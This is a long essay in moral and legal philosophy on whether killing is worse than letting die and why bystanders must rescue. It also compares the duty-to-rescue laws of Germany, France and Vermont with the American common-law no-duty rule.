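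Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could plead that he only stood there, and his plea would have some force. Rachels called it "no defense at all". He concluded that the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself, so a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons. Most killings do seem worse than most cases of letting die, but Rachels argued that people are reacting to the motives, because the killings they read about are mostly murders, while the cases of letting die they hear about usually involve humane doctors. The argument still had defenders two decades later, including Perrett (1996) in *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument*.

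### What the bathtub can prove

Scott Hill argues that the two cases differ in a way Rachels did not intend. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith could not merely let his cousin die, because the boy was in no danger until Smith attacked him. Hill therefore adds a third case, in which Jones finds the boy already drowning but insists on killing him rather than letting him die. Hill judges this worse than either of Rachels's cases, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

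Zak Kopeikin replied with two cases decided by a coin toss. Smith and Jones each find the cousin drowning and toss a coin to decide whether to hold him under or just watch. Smith's toss comes up for killing and Jones's for watching, and neither man seems worse than the other. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, has the same reaction but distrusts it. He argues that when a story stresses that only luck separates two acts, they seem equal even if they are not. For example, two drunk drivers mount the same kerb, and one of them kills a family who happened to be standing there. If we focus on the luck, the drivers seem equally bad, although even a consequentialist must admit that what they did had very different results. The coin cases would therefore seem equal whether or not killing is worse than letting die.

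Kopeikin also worried that the killing in Hill's example was more violent than the drowning. Hill therefore tells a gentler version, in which Jones finds an accidental gas leak that is about to kill his cousin, patches it, and then releases gas of his own. Hill finds this "at least a bit worse" than leaving the leak alone, which seems right, though it is less clear why. A man who rescues a child in order to kill him has a strong wish to be the killer, and perhaps we are condemning that wish rather than the killing. Hill answers that if killing were no worse than letting die, insisting on killing would be as morally neutral as insisting on wearing a green shirt to do it. This reply is good but not conclusive, since the wish could show cruelty or a love of power even if killing is no worse in itself.

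Frances Kamm imagines that the child could be brought back to life, but only if we killed the man who had killed him or let him die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that we may kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones. If she is right, the two cases differ morally even if the two men are equally wicked. Her example usefully separates what a man has done from how bad he is, but few people will have firm views about such an exchange.

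Shelly Kagan, also a critic of the doctrine, objects to Rachels's last step. Even if killing is no worse than letting die in the bathroom cases, it might be worse in others. Rachels's inference works only if each morally relevant factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and Kagan asks why the factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied. The same inference, applied to the boulder cases or a more exactly matched pair, could also support the opposite conclusion, that killing is always worse.

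Kamm holds more generally that a factor can matter in one context and not in another. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives an example from Kant, for whom happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. Brown thinks philosophers can keep the idea of adding up values if they avoid counting any part twice. But this does not help Rachels, because adding values this way is compatible with Kant's view and so does not require a factor to make the same difference everywhere.

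Warren Quinn's reply is the most fundamental, because it questions what the bathtub cases test. The doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and an act that is easier to justify may be just as bad when nothing justifies it. Quinn argues that the police need less justification than a neighbour to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. An inheritance comes nowhere near justifying what either Smith or Jones did, so the doctrine does not imply that Jones behaved better. Liu reports in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* that Philippa Foot admitted Jones might be just as evil as Smith. A fair test needs people who have a respectable reason for what they do, like the rescue worker with two dying men in the back, and in such cases the difference between killing and letting die reappears.

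### The case for equivalence

Rachels gave another argument, which doesn't depend on the bathtub, in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979). The main reason killing is wrong, he said, is that the victim ends up dead and so loses the good of life. But this is equally true of someone we let die. The lesser reasons, such as the family's grief, also apply to both. If the reasons against two acts are the same, he argued, neither act is worse. Rachels did not claim that every case of letting die is as bad as every killing, since motives, suffering and the victim's own wishes can differ. He also admitted that he might have missed some relevant difference.

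Rachels considered the moral differences that he knew had been proposed between killing and letting die. Richard Trammell had pointed out that a person can fully carry out a duty not to kill anyone, but not a duty to save everyone in need. Rachels replied that this reduces the number of people we have to save, without weakening our duty to each of them. Trammell also noted that if I fail to save someone, another person may still do so. Rachels answered that if I *let him die*, then nobody else saved him. He also didn't think it mattered that letting die is a kind of inaction, since one can insult a man by not shaking his hand and commit tax fraud by not reporting one's income.

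Rachels thought people overrate the difference between killing and letting die because they underrate how bad letting die is. He imagined a man reading in a room with a starving child, with a sandwich he doesn't need. If the man kept reading while she died, we would think him a moral monster.

Jonathan Bennett reached a similar conclusion from his own test, based on how many ways a person could have moved. It is very hard to see why that number should matter morally. Bennett thought killing seems worse because avoiding it is usually easier than saving someone, and we blame people more for harms they could easily have avoided. He also argued against the idea that a bystander only lets nature take its course. You can learn something about my conduct from a child's drowning if I was there and could have saved her, but not if I was elsewhere.

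Peter Singer's strong principle fits this view well, because what it requires depends on what we can prevent and what we would have to sacrifice, and never on who or what caused the danger. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, forcefully expresses the doubt behind this view. Suppose you must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. McMahan asks whether it is credible that how you act on a single occasion could matter more than all the extra life that will be lost.

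Defenders of the doctrine can answer with an example of Trammell's. A thief will take $1,000 from you unless you shoot a stranger. It would be very wrong to shoot. Now suppose someone asks you for $1,000 to save a stranger who will otherwise die. Refusing may be wrong, but it hardly seems as wrong as shooting him. Rachels admitted that he felt this too, but he distrusted the feeling because in both cases the stranger ends up dead and you keep your money. He suspected that the feeling came from self-interest. Well-off people lose little by a strict ban on killing, and it protects them. They would have to give up a great deal under a strict ban on letting people die, and would gain little from it because they are in no danger of starving.

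That may be part of the explanation, but Rachels offered no evidence for it. If it were the whole explanation, people in danger of starving should see much less difference between killing and letting die. The matching outcomes settle the question only if outcomes are all that count, which is the point in dispute. His argument from reasons has the same weakness, because he lists what happens to the victim and those around him but leaves out what the killer does to the victim without his consent.

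The trolley problem is a cleaner test than the bathtub case, because nobody in it is wicked. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think he may turn it, although that would be killing one person, while doing nothing would only be letting five die. Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that the fact that a threat is heading towards one group rather than another gives us no reason not to redirect it. Kamm replied by putting five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander would be free to turn the trolley or leave it, but clearly he must leave it. Equal numbers reveal the difference between killing five people and letting five die, which is harder to see when turning the trolley would save more lives.

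### Whose body is it?

Even if the doctrine matches our judgements, it still needs a justification. Foot thought that doing harm violates negative rights, which are rights against interference, and that these are stronger than positive rights to help. But Liu cites Alastair Norcross's worry that we may believe negative rights are stronger only because we already believe that killing is worse than letting die.

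Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the view that negative rights are stronger than positive ones by asking what makes a person's body his own. Suppose a man is trapped on a road that a driver must use to save several other people. If she may run him over whenever the others stand to gain more than he stands to lose, his refusal never makes any difference, and he is safe only when sparing him is best overall. Quinn argued that his body would then seem to belong to the community, and that it is his only if his say over what happens to it can sometimes prevail against the greater needs of others.

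Frances Howard-Snyder objected that other ways of dividing up rights would serve just as well. We could give priority to rights over the upper half of the body, or to the rights of children over those of adults. These divisions are arbitrary, but she found no feature of negative rights in Quinn's argument that made his division less arbitrary.

Woollard tries to supply that feature with the idea of imposition. Other people's needs can intrude on what is mine if someone acts so that a harmful process reaches my body, as when a driver runs me over, or if I am morally required to use my body or belongings for somebody else's sake. She argues that nothing really belongs to me unless I am protected against both, so we need constraints against doing harm as well as permissions to allow it. This is a fair answer to Howard-Snyder, since a line drawn at the waist has nothing to do with imposition.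 But her argument doesn't establish how much protection ownership requires, and my body would surely still be mine if there were a few exceptions.

Kai Draper appeals to freedom instead. A duty to help typically demands one particular action, while a duty not to harm usually leaves many options open. Liu asks why the benefit of being thrown a life preserver when you are drowning should not make up for the burden of having to throw one to someone else. When the burden is that small, the benefit seems to make up for it.

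Liu's own defence of the doctrine is that killing involves an evil that letting die does not. If I let a man die, he loses his life and his authority over it. If I kill him, he loses both, and I also unjustly interfere with his authority over himself. Liu argues that such interference is bad even when it does no damage. For example, a scientist who aims a mind-control device at someone wrongs him even if the device fails. This argument supports only a modest version of the doctrine, that killing one innocent person is harder to justify than letting one die. It leaves open whether killing one is harder to justify than letting five die.

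Samuel Scheffler starts from the practice of holding people responsible. To hold myself to any moral requirement, I must see myself as regulating my own conduct, which is something I do, not something I merely allow to happen. He argues that our moral requirements must therefore reflect some distinction between doing and allowing. If they told us only to bring about the best available outcome, we would have to treat everyone's choices, including our own, merely as means to it. Yet whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming him would do any good. Scheffler gives a good reason to keep *some* distinction, but this leaves open how much weight it should carry.

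A special concern with one's own conduct also leads to awkward cases. Nathan Hanna imagines a woman who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who is about to drink from it. If she can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn him. But she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Failing to stop a harm one has set in motion therefore seems worse than merely allowing harm, but not as bad as doing it. Ingmar Persson finds something self-indulgent in caring more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's.

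### Can wording change the verdict?

Since so much of this debate rests on intuitions, it matters whether those intuitions are stable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the version that Voorhoeve (2009), in *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, quotes, the United States is preparing for an outbreak. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths, but the programmes were the same:

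| What the group read | Certain outcome | Gamble | Chose certainty | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

Kahneman and Tversky explained the reversal by saying that people mind a loss more than missing a gain of the same size. People see the 200 survivors as a gain when the choice is described in terms of saving lives, but see the 400 victims as a loss when it is described in terms of deaths. Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thought this threatened the doctrine. Killing may seem worse than letting die only because we think of killing as taking away a life and of letting die as failing to provide one. If a change of wording can reverse people's choices, perhaps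 we should not trust their intuitions about killing either.

Kamm answers the suggestion about losses with a case in which poisonous snakes will reach town in a few hours and you are driving five healthy people to hospital for protective anti-venom. A sixth healthy person is blocking the road, and you will be too late unless you drive over her. Any of the six who died would lose a life they now have, but you still may not kill the one to save the five.

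In *Doing, allowing, gains, and losses*, Colombo (2018) reverses the explanation. He argues that the wording changes whether people see the same choice as doing harm or allowing it, and that they take more risks to avoid causing extra deaths than to prevent deaths. The distinction between doing and allowing would then help to explain the experiment. But this is awkward for the doctrine in another way, because it means that wording can affect whether an act seems to do harm or allow it.

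Kamm thinks we can settle the correct classification by asking what would have happened if the agent had not intervened, except where a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Colombo objects that this assumes a particular account of the distinction, but still thinks our intuitions may be reliable in clear cases, though wording can sway them in borderline ones. The disease problem is surely borderline, since neither programme involves attacking anybody. It therefore gives us little reason to doubt our judgement about someone holding a child under water.

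Another finding suggests that some arguments for the doctrine may be circular. Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2008) reported that people's moral judgement of behaviour affects whether they class it as doing or allowing, and David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) reported a similar influence in end-of-life cases. If people call a doctor's act killing partly because they already condemn it, they can't use the case as evidence that killing is worse than letting die. Cushman and colleagues did not see this as a special problem for the doctrine, because moral judgement also affects what people say about causation and intention. Still, the finding is a good reason to test the doctrine on cases that everyone would classify the same way, whatever they think of the agent.

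### What the doctrine leaves in place

The doctrine does not by itself excuse the passer-by, because it only compares two ways of being involved in a death, and one act can be easier to justify than another without being justified. Suppose, for illustration, that he may refuse to wade in only if he would lose a leg by doing so, and that he may not hold the child under even to save his own life. Killing her would then be much harder to justify than letting her die, as the doctrine requires, but saving his shoes from ruin would justify neither.

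The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives parents who do not feed their children as a morally appalling example of letting die. Killing in self-defence, however, can be acceptable. Foot and Quinn both think people can have a right to be helped, though a weaker one than their right not to be harmed. Foot, who firmly distinguished killing from letting die, also wrote that there is "surely something wrong with us" when we let people abroad starve.

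Woollard's defence includes permissions to allow harm, but it does not excuse a passer-by who lets the child drown. People can own their bodies without being free to refuse every request for help. They need only be free to refuse heavy or unlimited demands, and spending an hour in wet clothes is neither. So Singer does not need Rachels's claim that letting die is as bad as killing. He needs only the weaker claim that it is wrong to let someone die when one could save them with little sacrifice, and a defender of the doctrine can accept that. She cannot accept a rescuer shoving another child into deep water, even if that is the only way to reach the first one in time.

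## Why must the passer-by help, having done nothing to cause the danger?

Philosophers find it much easier to agree that the passer-by must rescue the child than to agree on why, because he did not endanger her or promise to look after her. The reason affects how far the duty extends. If he must help because a child's death is bad, he has the same reason to prevent deaths anywhere, but if he must help because this child has a claim on him, he may owe nothing similar to people he never meets.

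### Preventing harm

Consequentialists have the simplest explanation. The passer-by must wade in because that has the best result, and rescue is just one way of preventing harm.

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, the political theorist David Miller uses two cases to object to basing the duty to rescue on good results. In one, the passer-by is a relief worker hurrying to catch a weekly plane to Africa, where a famine relief operation will stall without him. If he stops for the child, he will miss the plane and more people will die than he saves. In the other, a tyrant such as Pol Pot is sinking in quicksand and will go on harming people if he lives. Miller thinks that the relief worker must save the child, and that whoever finds the tyrant must pull him out unless the tyrant is an immediate threat to those around him, in which case leaving him there would be a form of defence.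 Both rescues make the overall result worse, so if there is still a duty to carry them out, it can't rest on good results.

A consequentialist can reply that the relief worker should leave the child and catch his plane, and that nobody should rescue the tyrant. Peter Unger argued that people respond more strongly to conspicuous needs, which would explain why we feel otherwise without showing that we are right. Alternatively, a consequentialist can treat rescue as a practical rule, to be broken only on compelling evidence that breaking it will prevent more harm. The relief worker can be sure of saving the child, but he can't be sure that nobody else will run the operation. Even the tyrant might change after being rescued. Miller answers that we still believe in the duty when told that ignoring the victim would certainly save more lives.

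But some critics of consequentialism don't share that belief. Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, imagines someone on the way to post money that will save ten starving people, but only if it goes today. Stopping for a drowning child means missing the post. Bauhn thinks one must stop, because nobody else can reach the child but somebody else might send the money. He concedes that if nobody else could save the ten either, one should save them and let the child drown. Miller's relief worker is in that position. We also struggle to imagine being certain about a famine thousands of miles away, so our judgements may reflect the doubts we would have in real life.

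Bauhn has another objection. Suppose the child's parents, a paid lifeguard and the person who pushed her in are standing by the pond. Each has a stronger duty to act than a passer-by does, even if any of them could save her equally well. Consequentialists can say that the world goes better when parents and lifeguards have special responsibilities. They have more trouble accounting for the idea that the passer-by owes the rescue *to the child*, because they count her life as simply one of the goods at stake.

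### What nobody could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts from what people can justify to one another. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing how it and its alternatives would affect the people who had to live with them. Only the reasons of individuals count, and they must be reasons that anyone in the same position would have. Small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a terrible burden on one.

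Scanlon's Rescue Principle requires us to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when we can do so "by making only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". Gilabert (2007), in *Contractualism and Poverty Relief*, sets out how Scanlon defends it against rival principles. A drowning child could reasonably reject a principle that made helping good but never required, because her reason to want to live is far stronger than anyone's reason to want dry shoes. Anyone could reasonably reject a principle that made us give other people's interests the same weight as our own in every decision, because it would constantly disrupt the projects and relationships that people have strong reason to value. The Rescue Principle avoids both objections. It also takes account of what a person has already given, so that many small sacrifices can't add up to an unlimited one.

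This explains better than consequentialism does why a passer-by who does nothing wrongs the child herself, since he could not justify his inaction to her. But the argument may demand more than Scanlon wants. Elizabeth Ashford argues that contractualism could demand as much as utilitarianism, because it compares people's claims and those of the very poor are so urgent. Gilabert isn't sure that it would demand quite that much, but he agrees that it would require more than the Rescue Principle does when most rich people do nothing.

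Miller objects that the Rescue Principle does not distinguish a child drowning in front of us from anyone else we could help. In his example of a relief worker, each famine victim has as strong a reason as the drowning child to object to being abandoned, so nothing in the theory singles out the child. This is a defect only if we owe the child more than we owe others in need, which Singer would deny.

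### Kant and the freedom to choose whom to help

Kant considered a man who respects everyone's rights but never helps anybody. We can imagine a world in which everyone lived like this, but Kant thought the man could not consistently will it, because he would sometimes need help himself. Formosa and Sticker, in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, point out that this argument rules out very little. Someone who resolved to help others once in his whole life could consistently will that everybody do the same, since people in trouble would still have some hope of help. Galvin, in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, likewise notes that Kant's argument rules out a policy of never helping but does not show which policy we should have instead.

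Kant wrote that we must treat people as ends in themselves, which he thought meant making their goals our own as far as we can. But he still left latitude, or room to choose how much to do and for whom. Philosophers call a duty with this latitude imperfect and a duty without it perfect. Repaying a debt is a perfect duty. If you owe Mary $500 on Monday, you can't instead give $300 to someone more deserving on Thursday. Schroeder (2013), in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, contrasts ruining a $250 suit to save a drowning child with sending $250 to Oxfam to help a starving person. Most people think we have some choice about sending the money but must save the child.

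This latitude is hard to define. A duty that specifies exactly what we must do seems to leave no choice, but one that requires nothing in particular hardly seems to be a duty. Having several options does not make a duty imperfect, because a debtor who can pay by cheque or with five $100 bills still has a perfect duty to pay. Other writers distinguish the two kinds of duty differently. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius held that a perfect right entitles its holder to use force to obtain what is due. John Stuart Mill defined an imperfect duty as one that gives nobody in particular a right to its performance.

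Whichever definition we use, the pond case is a problem for Kant's view. If rescue were an imperfect duty like any other, the passer-by could justify walking on by saying that he had saved someone last month and meant to do so again next year. The Philosophers' Magazine classes the pond rescue as an imperfect duty because there may be many ways to fulfil such duties. But there may be only one way to save this child, and helping someone else tomorrow would not save the child.

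Kantians have several ways to avoid this problem. Stohr (2011) argues in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid* that we may decline only some opportunities to help. According to *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness*, the latitude "shrinks away" in certain circumstances. *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* distinguishes a perfect duty to rescue, which requires a particular act, from an imperfect duty to help the needy, which requires us to make helping them one of our goals. These proposals correctly imply that we must save the child in the pond, but we still need to know why that case leaves us no choice.

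One explanation is that walking past a drowning child would show indifference. Formosa and Sticker treat indifference to others as a vice, and avoiding it as a minimum everyone must meet, however much freedom we have above it. Barbara Herman similarly argues that a person can't take other people's needs seriously and yet do nothing when she could easily save someone. This explanation works well for an ordinary passer-by, but less well for a doctor who has spent twenty years treating refugees and one evening, tired and late for dinner, leaves a child to drown. She is plainly not indifferent to people in general, yet it would be odd to count her twenty years of work in her favour here. Her wrong seems to be that she failed this child, whatever she has done for others.

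### Fellow citizens

Some philosophers explain the duty by what citizens owe one another. On this view, people live under a state so that it can protect their basic rights, and they mostly do their part by obeying the law and paying taxes. Occasionally they must act in person, for example by reporting a fire. The passer-by is likewise a kind of conscript, who stands in for the emergency services until they arrive.

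Arthur Ripstein holds that someone who fails to rescue a fellow citizen breaches a duty to society as a whole. Valentini, in *Social Samaritan Justice*, tests this against a real case. On 29 October 2012, Glenda Moore was driving away from Hurricane Sandy when her car got stuck on Staten Island. The current swept away her sons, aged two and four. She knocked on several doors, but nobody helped, and searchers found the boys' bodies a few days later. It would be strange to tell a neighbour who had turned her away that he had wronged society rather than her. Valentini therefore proposes that Moore had a right to help from the state. Since the state can't have rescuers everywhere, a citizen who is well placed to help must do so on its behalf, and if he refuses, he wrongs the person in need.

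This is an improvement, but Miller has a counterexample to any account based on citizenship. If you are travelling abroad and see someone drowning, your duty to save her is just as strong as it would be at home. Valentini accepts that you ought to help, but holds that help between members of separate political communities is a matter of beneficence, so a foreigner has no right to it.

Miller also tests whether the duty comes from shared citizenship by asking how much risk a rescuer must take. If it did, we would expect her to have to accept more danger for a compatriot than for a foreigner, and he thinks she does not. Few of us would think that our duty to wade in for a drowning child depended on the child's nationality. Miller allows that a rescuer who can save only one of the two may prefer her compatriot, but this preference may only settle which of two people with equal claims she should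 help, as a preference for a friend would.

### Does the child have a right to be rescued?

Miller himself thinks rescue is a duty of justice. The child has a right to be saved, the passer-by owes it to her, and other people may make him do it. Most positive duties of justice come from something that has happened between people, such as a promise, or from a role, such as being a lifeguard. Miller thinks this one comes from the encounter itself, in which one human being depends entirely on another. Nearness matters to him largely because it usually brings about such an encounter. He adds that the duty hardly limits anyone's freedom, because most people rarely if ever come across a stranger who needs rescuing.

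Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, based the duty on everyone's right to basic well-being. In his example, Carr is lying on a deserted beach beside his motorboat when he sees a man drowning. Carr could swim out or throw a rope, but he can't be bothered. Bauhn, who develops Gewirth's view, says we have a duty to help when our help is necessary to save someone and we can give it without losing our own basic well-being.

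Valentini doubts that need and an easy chance to help can create a right. She imagines that Tom and Greg set out on the same excursion, Tom with a hired guide, Jack, and Greg alone. Both get hurt, and Jack can easily help both. He ought to, but only Tom has a contract with him, so it is unclear what entitles Greg to his help. If Greg had a right because only Jack could save him, the right would disappear as soon as another capable person came along. Miller replies to this last point that when several people could help, they hold the duty together.

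Valentini assumes that Greg's right would have to be a special right, held only against Jack. It could instead be a general right, which everyone has against anyone who can easily save them, just as everyone has a right not to be run over by whoever happens to be driving. Then there would be no mystery about where the right comes from. But this would be a problem for Miller, who wants the duty to be narrow, because a starving person abroad could claim the same right against anyone able to send money. Basing the right on the encounter keeps the duty narrow, but it is much harder to see how meeting somebody could create a right.

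### Indecency and the libertarian denial

Perhaps the child has no right to be rescued. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that she was dying of a fever and that only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's hand could save her. She would have no right to make him fly across the country to do it. If he had only to cross the room, he ought to do it, and refusing would be indecent. But she thought it still would not be unjust, because it would be shocking if people's rights faded away as they became harder to respect. On this view, a passer-by who leaves the child to drown behaves appallingly but does not violate her rights.

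Thomson's argument isn't decisive. A shop that accepts returns for thirty days doesn't take away a customer's right by refusing a return on day thirty-one, because the right never covered that day. Similarly, the child might have a right to be saved that covers only rescues requiring a small sacrifice.

The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson denies that anyone has an *enforceable* duty to help. According to *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson's Libertarian Challenge* (Gilabert, 2006), he asks which rules people with different interests and values would all find worth accepting. He argues that everybody gains from a ban on force, but that a right to be helped would reduce the helper's freedom, while refusing to help leaves the person in need no worse off than before. Narveson does regard helping as a duty of virtue when it requires only a modest sacrifice, so other people may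 encourage us to help and criticise us if we don't, but they may not force us. Temkin (2004), in *Thinking about the needy*, objects that Narveson treats morality too narrowly, as the rules that people may be forced to follow.

Gilabert's main objection is that Narveson's bargain does not produce libertarian rules. Narveson says that anybody might need help because of accident or disease, which looks like a reason to make helping compulsory. He resists this because rich and powerful people can expect to give more help than they receive. But if people bargain knowing how powerful they are, the powerful may also refuse to ban force, since they could gain by robbing the weak. If nobody knows what position they will have, they should all want some compulsory help. Suppose a person needs 4.5 units of income to meet basic needs. One scheme gives two people 4 and 6, and another gives them 4.5 and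 5.5. Someone who doesn't know which person she will be has good reason to choose the second. Likewise, someone who might turn out to be either the drowning child or the passer-by would surely give up the shoes.

This is a serious problem for Narveson, but not for libertarians such as Robert Nozick, who start from people's rights over what they own rather than from a bargain. Davis (2024), in *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, defends a view he calls minimalist, on which people are obliged to contribute to aid only if they have voluntarily taken on that obligation. He also argues that moral intuitions are poor evidence here. Setting them aside would greatly weaken the argument from the pond, but would also make the belief that we may keep what is ours harder to defend.

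### What difference would a right make?

If the child has a right to be rescued, a passer-by who doesn't help wrongs her in particular, and she has a complaint that other people do not. But such a right need not guarantee rescue. Miller follows the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that if two people are drowning and a rescuer can save only one, the other can't complain of being wronged. If he saves neither, he wrongs both. He also could not escape the duty by handcuffing himself to a tree.

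A right to be rescued also affects what other people may do. Miller imagines a non-swimmer on a beach with a strong swimmer who is calmly watching someone drown. He thinks the non-swimmer may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless the swimmer goes in, though he leaves open whether the law should force people to rescue. Valentini holds that forcing someone to carry out a duty of beneficence always wrongs him in one respect, but that other considerations can outweigh this. So with a life at stake, even someone who denies that the drowning person has a right to be rescued might allow the threat.

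The right also affects who owes compensation. If the child survives with lasting injuries because the passer-by refused to act, then on Miller's view she can claim compensation from him. Someone who rescues in another's place may also have a claim. Suppose a lifeguard won't get up until he has finished his beer and sandwich, so you swim out instead. Miller thinks you can demand that the lifeguard pay for anything you lose, because the rescue was his duty.

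Even if the child has no right to be rescued, it doesn't follow that the passer-by may walk on. Miller points out that we can have a duty to do something, such as show gratitude, even when nobody has a right to it, and that neglecting such a duty is wrong. Thomson could therefore condemn the passer-by as harshly as Miller does. But she would find it harder to explain why the child has a grievance against the passer-by that a horrified onlooker does not.

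## Should the law punish people who do not rescue?

In most American states, a passer-by who lets a child drown in a pond commits no crime, and the child's parents cannot win damages from him. In France he could go to prison. American and French lawmakers need not disagree about whether he did wrong, because lawmakers can think an act is wrong and still choose not to punish it.

### The no-duty rule

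The United States inherited from England the common law, a body of law that judges built up case by case. Under the common law, a stranger has no duty to rescue someone in danger, even if he could do it without risk or inconvenience. Law students often learn the rule from *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a decision of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania.

John Bigan ran a strip mine in Pennsylvania, where he had dug a trench with banks 16 to 18 feet high and 8 to 10 feet of water in it. On 25 September 1957 Joseph Yania, who ran another mine, came with a companion to discuss business, and Bigan asked them to help him start a pump. Bigan and the companion went down to the pump. Yania, who was 33, jumped from the top of the bank into the water and drowned.

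His widow sued. She said that Bigan had taunted and enticed Yania into jumping, had failed to warn him of the danger, and had then done nothing reasonable to save him. Bigan asked for the case to be dismissed without a trial, so the judges had to assume the facts she alleged were true, but they still ruled against her. They said that taunting a young child into the water might make someone liable, but Yania was an adult in full possession of his faculties. A landowner may have to warn visitors about hidden dangers, but Yania could see the water as well as Bigan could. The judges also said that seeing Yania in danger gave Bigan "no legal, although a moral, obligation or duty" to help.

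Bigan was much more involved than the passer-by at the pond. He had dug the trench and invited Yania to it, and the judges assumed that he had also urged Yania to jump. If Bigan had no legal duty to attempt a rescue, a passer-by certainly has none. But there was no trial, so nobody established whether Bigan could have saved Yania easily.

In her first two claims, the widow tried to bring Bigan under exceptions to the rule. Groninger's *No Duty to Rescue* lists five. A person may have to help if he injured the victim negligently, if he injured the victim innocently, if the two have a special relationship, if he has begun the rescue, or if a statute requires it. Special relationships include those between parents and small children, employers and employees, and lifeguards and the swimmers they are paid to watch. Oddly, under the fourth exception, a man who wades halfway to the child and turns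 back may be liable, though he would not be if he had stayed on shore.

Thomas Macaulay, who drafted a penal code for India in 1837, gave an example of how much depends on these relationships. A man fails to tell a traveller that a river is too swollen to cross, and the traveller drowns. Macaulay held that this is murder if the traveller had hired the man as a guide, or if the authorities had stationed him there to give warnings. It is not murder if the traveller had no claim on the man except "that of humanity". Freeman points out in *Criminal Liability and the Duty to Aid the Distressed* that Macaulay's argument mostly restates the existing law. The law does not require strangers to help, but that does not show that it should not.

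American judges have widened the exceptions to the rule that there is no general legal duty to rescue, but the rule survives. Heyman (1994), in *Foundations of the Duty to Rescue*, doubts that practical difficulties explain this. He thinks the deeper reason is uncertainty about whether a legal duty would be justified in principle.

### Laws that require rescue

Many countries impose a legal duty to rescue. The laws in Germany, France and the US state of Vermont all apply to strangers, and none requires a dangerous rescue, but their penalties are very different.

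| | Germany, section 323c | France, article 223-6 | Vermont, title 12, section 519 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When one must help** | In an accident, a common danger or an emergency, if help is necessary | When a person is in peril and one could help in person or by calling for help | When one knows that another person faces grave physical harm |
| **When one need not** | If one could not reasonably be expected to help, especially because of serious danger to oneself or other important duties | If helping would put oneself or others at risk | If helping would be dangerous or interfere with important duties to others, or if others are already helping |
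| **Maximum penalty** | One year in prison, or a fine | Five years in prison and a fine of €75,000 | A fine of $100 |

Service Public's *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?* (2026), a French government guide, gives a higher maximum penalty of seven years in prison and a €100,000 fine when the victim is under 16. In one of its examples, a woman is trapped in a car in a fast-flowing river after a collision. The other driver calls the emergency services but stays out of the water, and he commits no offence because going in would endanger him. A government reply published by the Assemblée nationale explains that the French article mentions acting in person *or* calling for help, but the courts require both if both are needed. At a shallow pond, a phone call alone would not be enough.

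French prosecutors do use the law. *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act* (1982), a study of the Vermont statute, reports that in 1962 France imprisoned 52 people for failing to rescue and fined 12. In 2009 the Cour de cassation (2009), France's highest criminal court, upheld a six-month suspended sentence for a doctor. His conviction is weak evidence of how French courts treat passers-by, because he was on call. The law also still causes political argument. In April 2025, during debate on a bill about assisted dying, the deputy Bazin (2025) argued in a failed amendment, *Amendement n° AS365*, that France could not consistently punish people for failing to help someone in danger while legalising assisted suicide.

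Vermont's duty-to-rescue law took effect in March 1968. Legislators passed it mainly because doctors and ambulance crews said they feared being sued if they helped accident victims, so it also protects unpaid helpers from claims for damages unless they are grossly negligent. *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act* found no prosecutions in the law's first fourteen years, based on enquiries to the state's criminal records office and three local prosecutors. In 1981 Vermont's highest court held that the law did not require bystanders to step into a fight. A 2009 state bill, Howard's *H.289*, proposed a fine of $1,000, but the maximum is still $100 in the Vermont General Assembly's *Emergency medical care*, which includes changes made up to 2025. Rhode Island is stricter, with up to six months in prison, a $500 fine, or both.

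Vermont's duty to rescue is less unusual than it once was. Kaufman (2019), in *Protectors of Predators or Prey*, counted 29 American states with some duty to rescue or to report. Many of these laws would not cover a child drowning in a pond, since a duty to report a crime does not require anyone to save the child. Kaufman found that prosecutors seldom, if ever, charge anyone under these laws.

### Is failing to rescue a way of harming?

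Many liberals accept some version of John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. This seems to make rescue laws hard to justify. If the passer-by merely fails to benefit the child, punishing him looks like punishing someone for being ungenerous.

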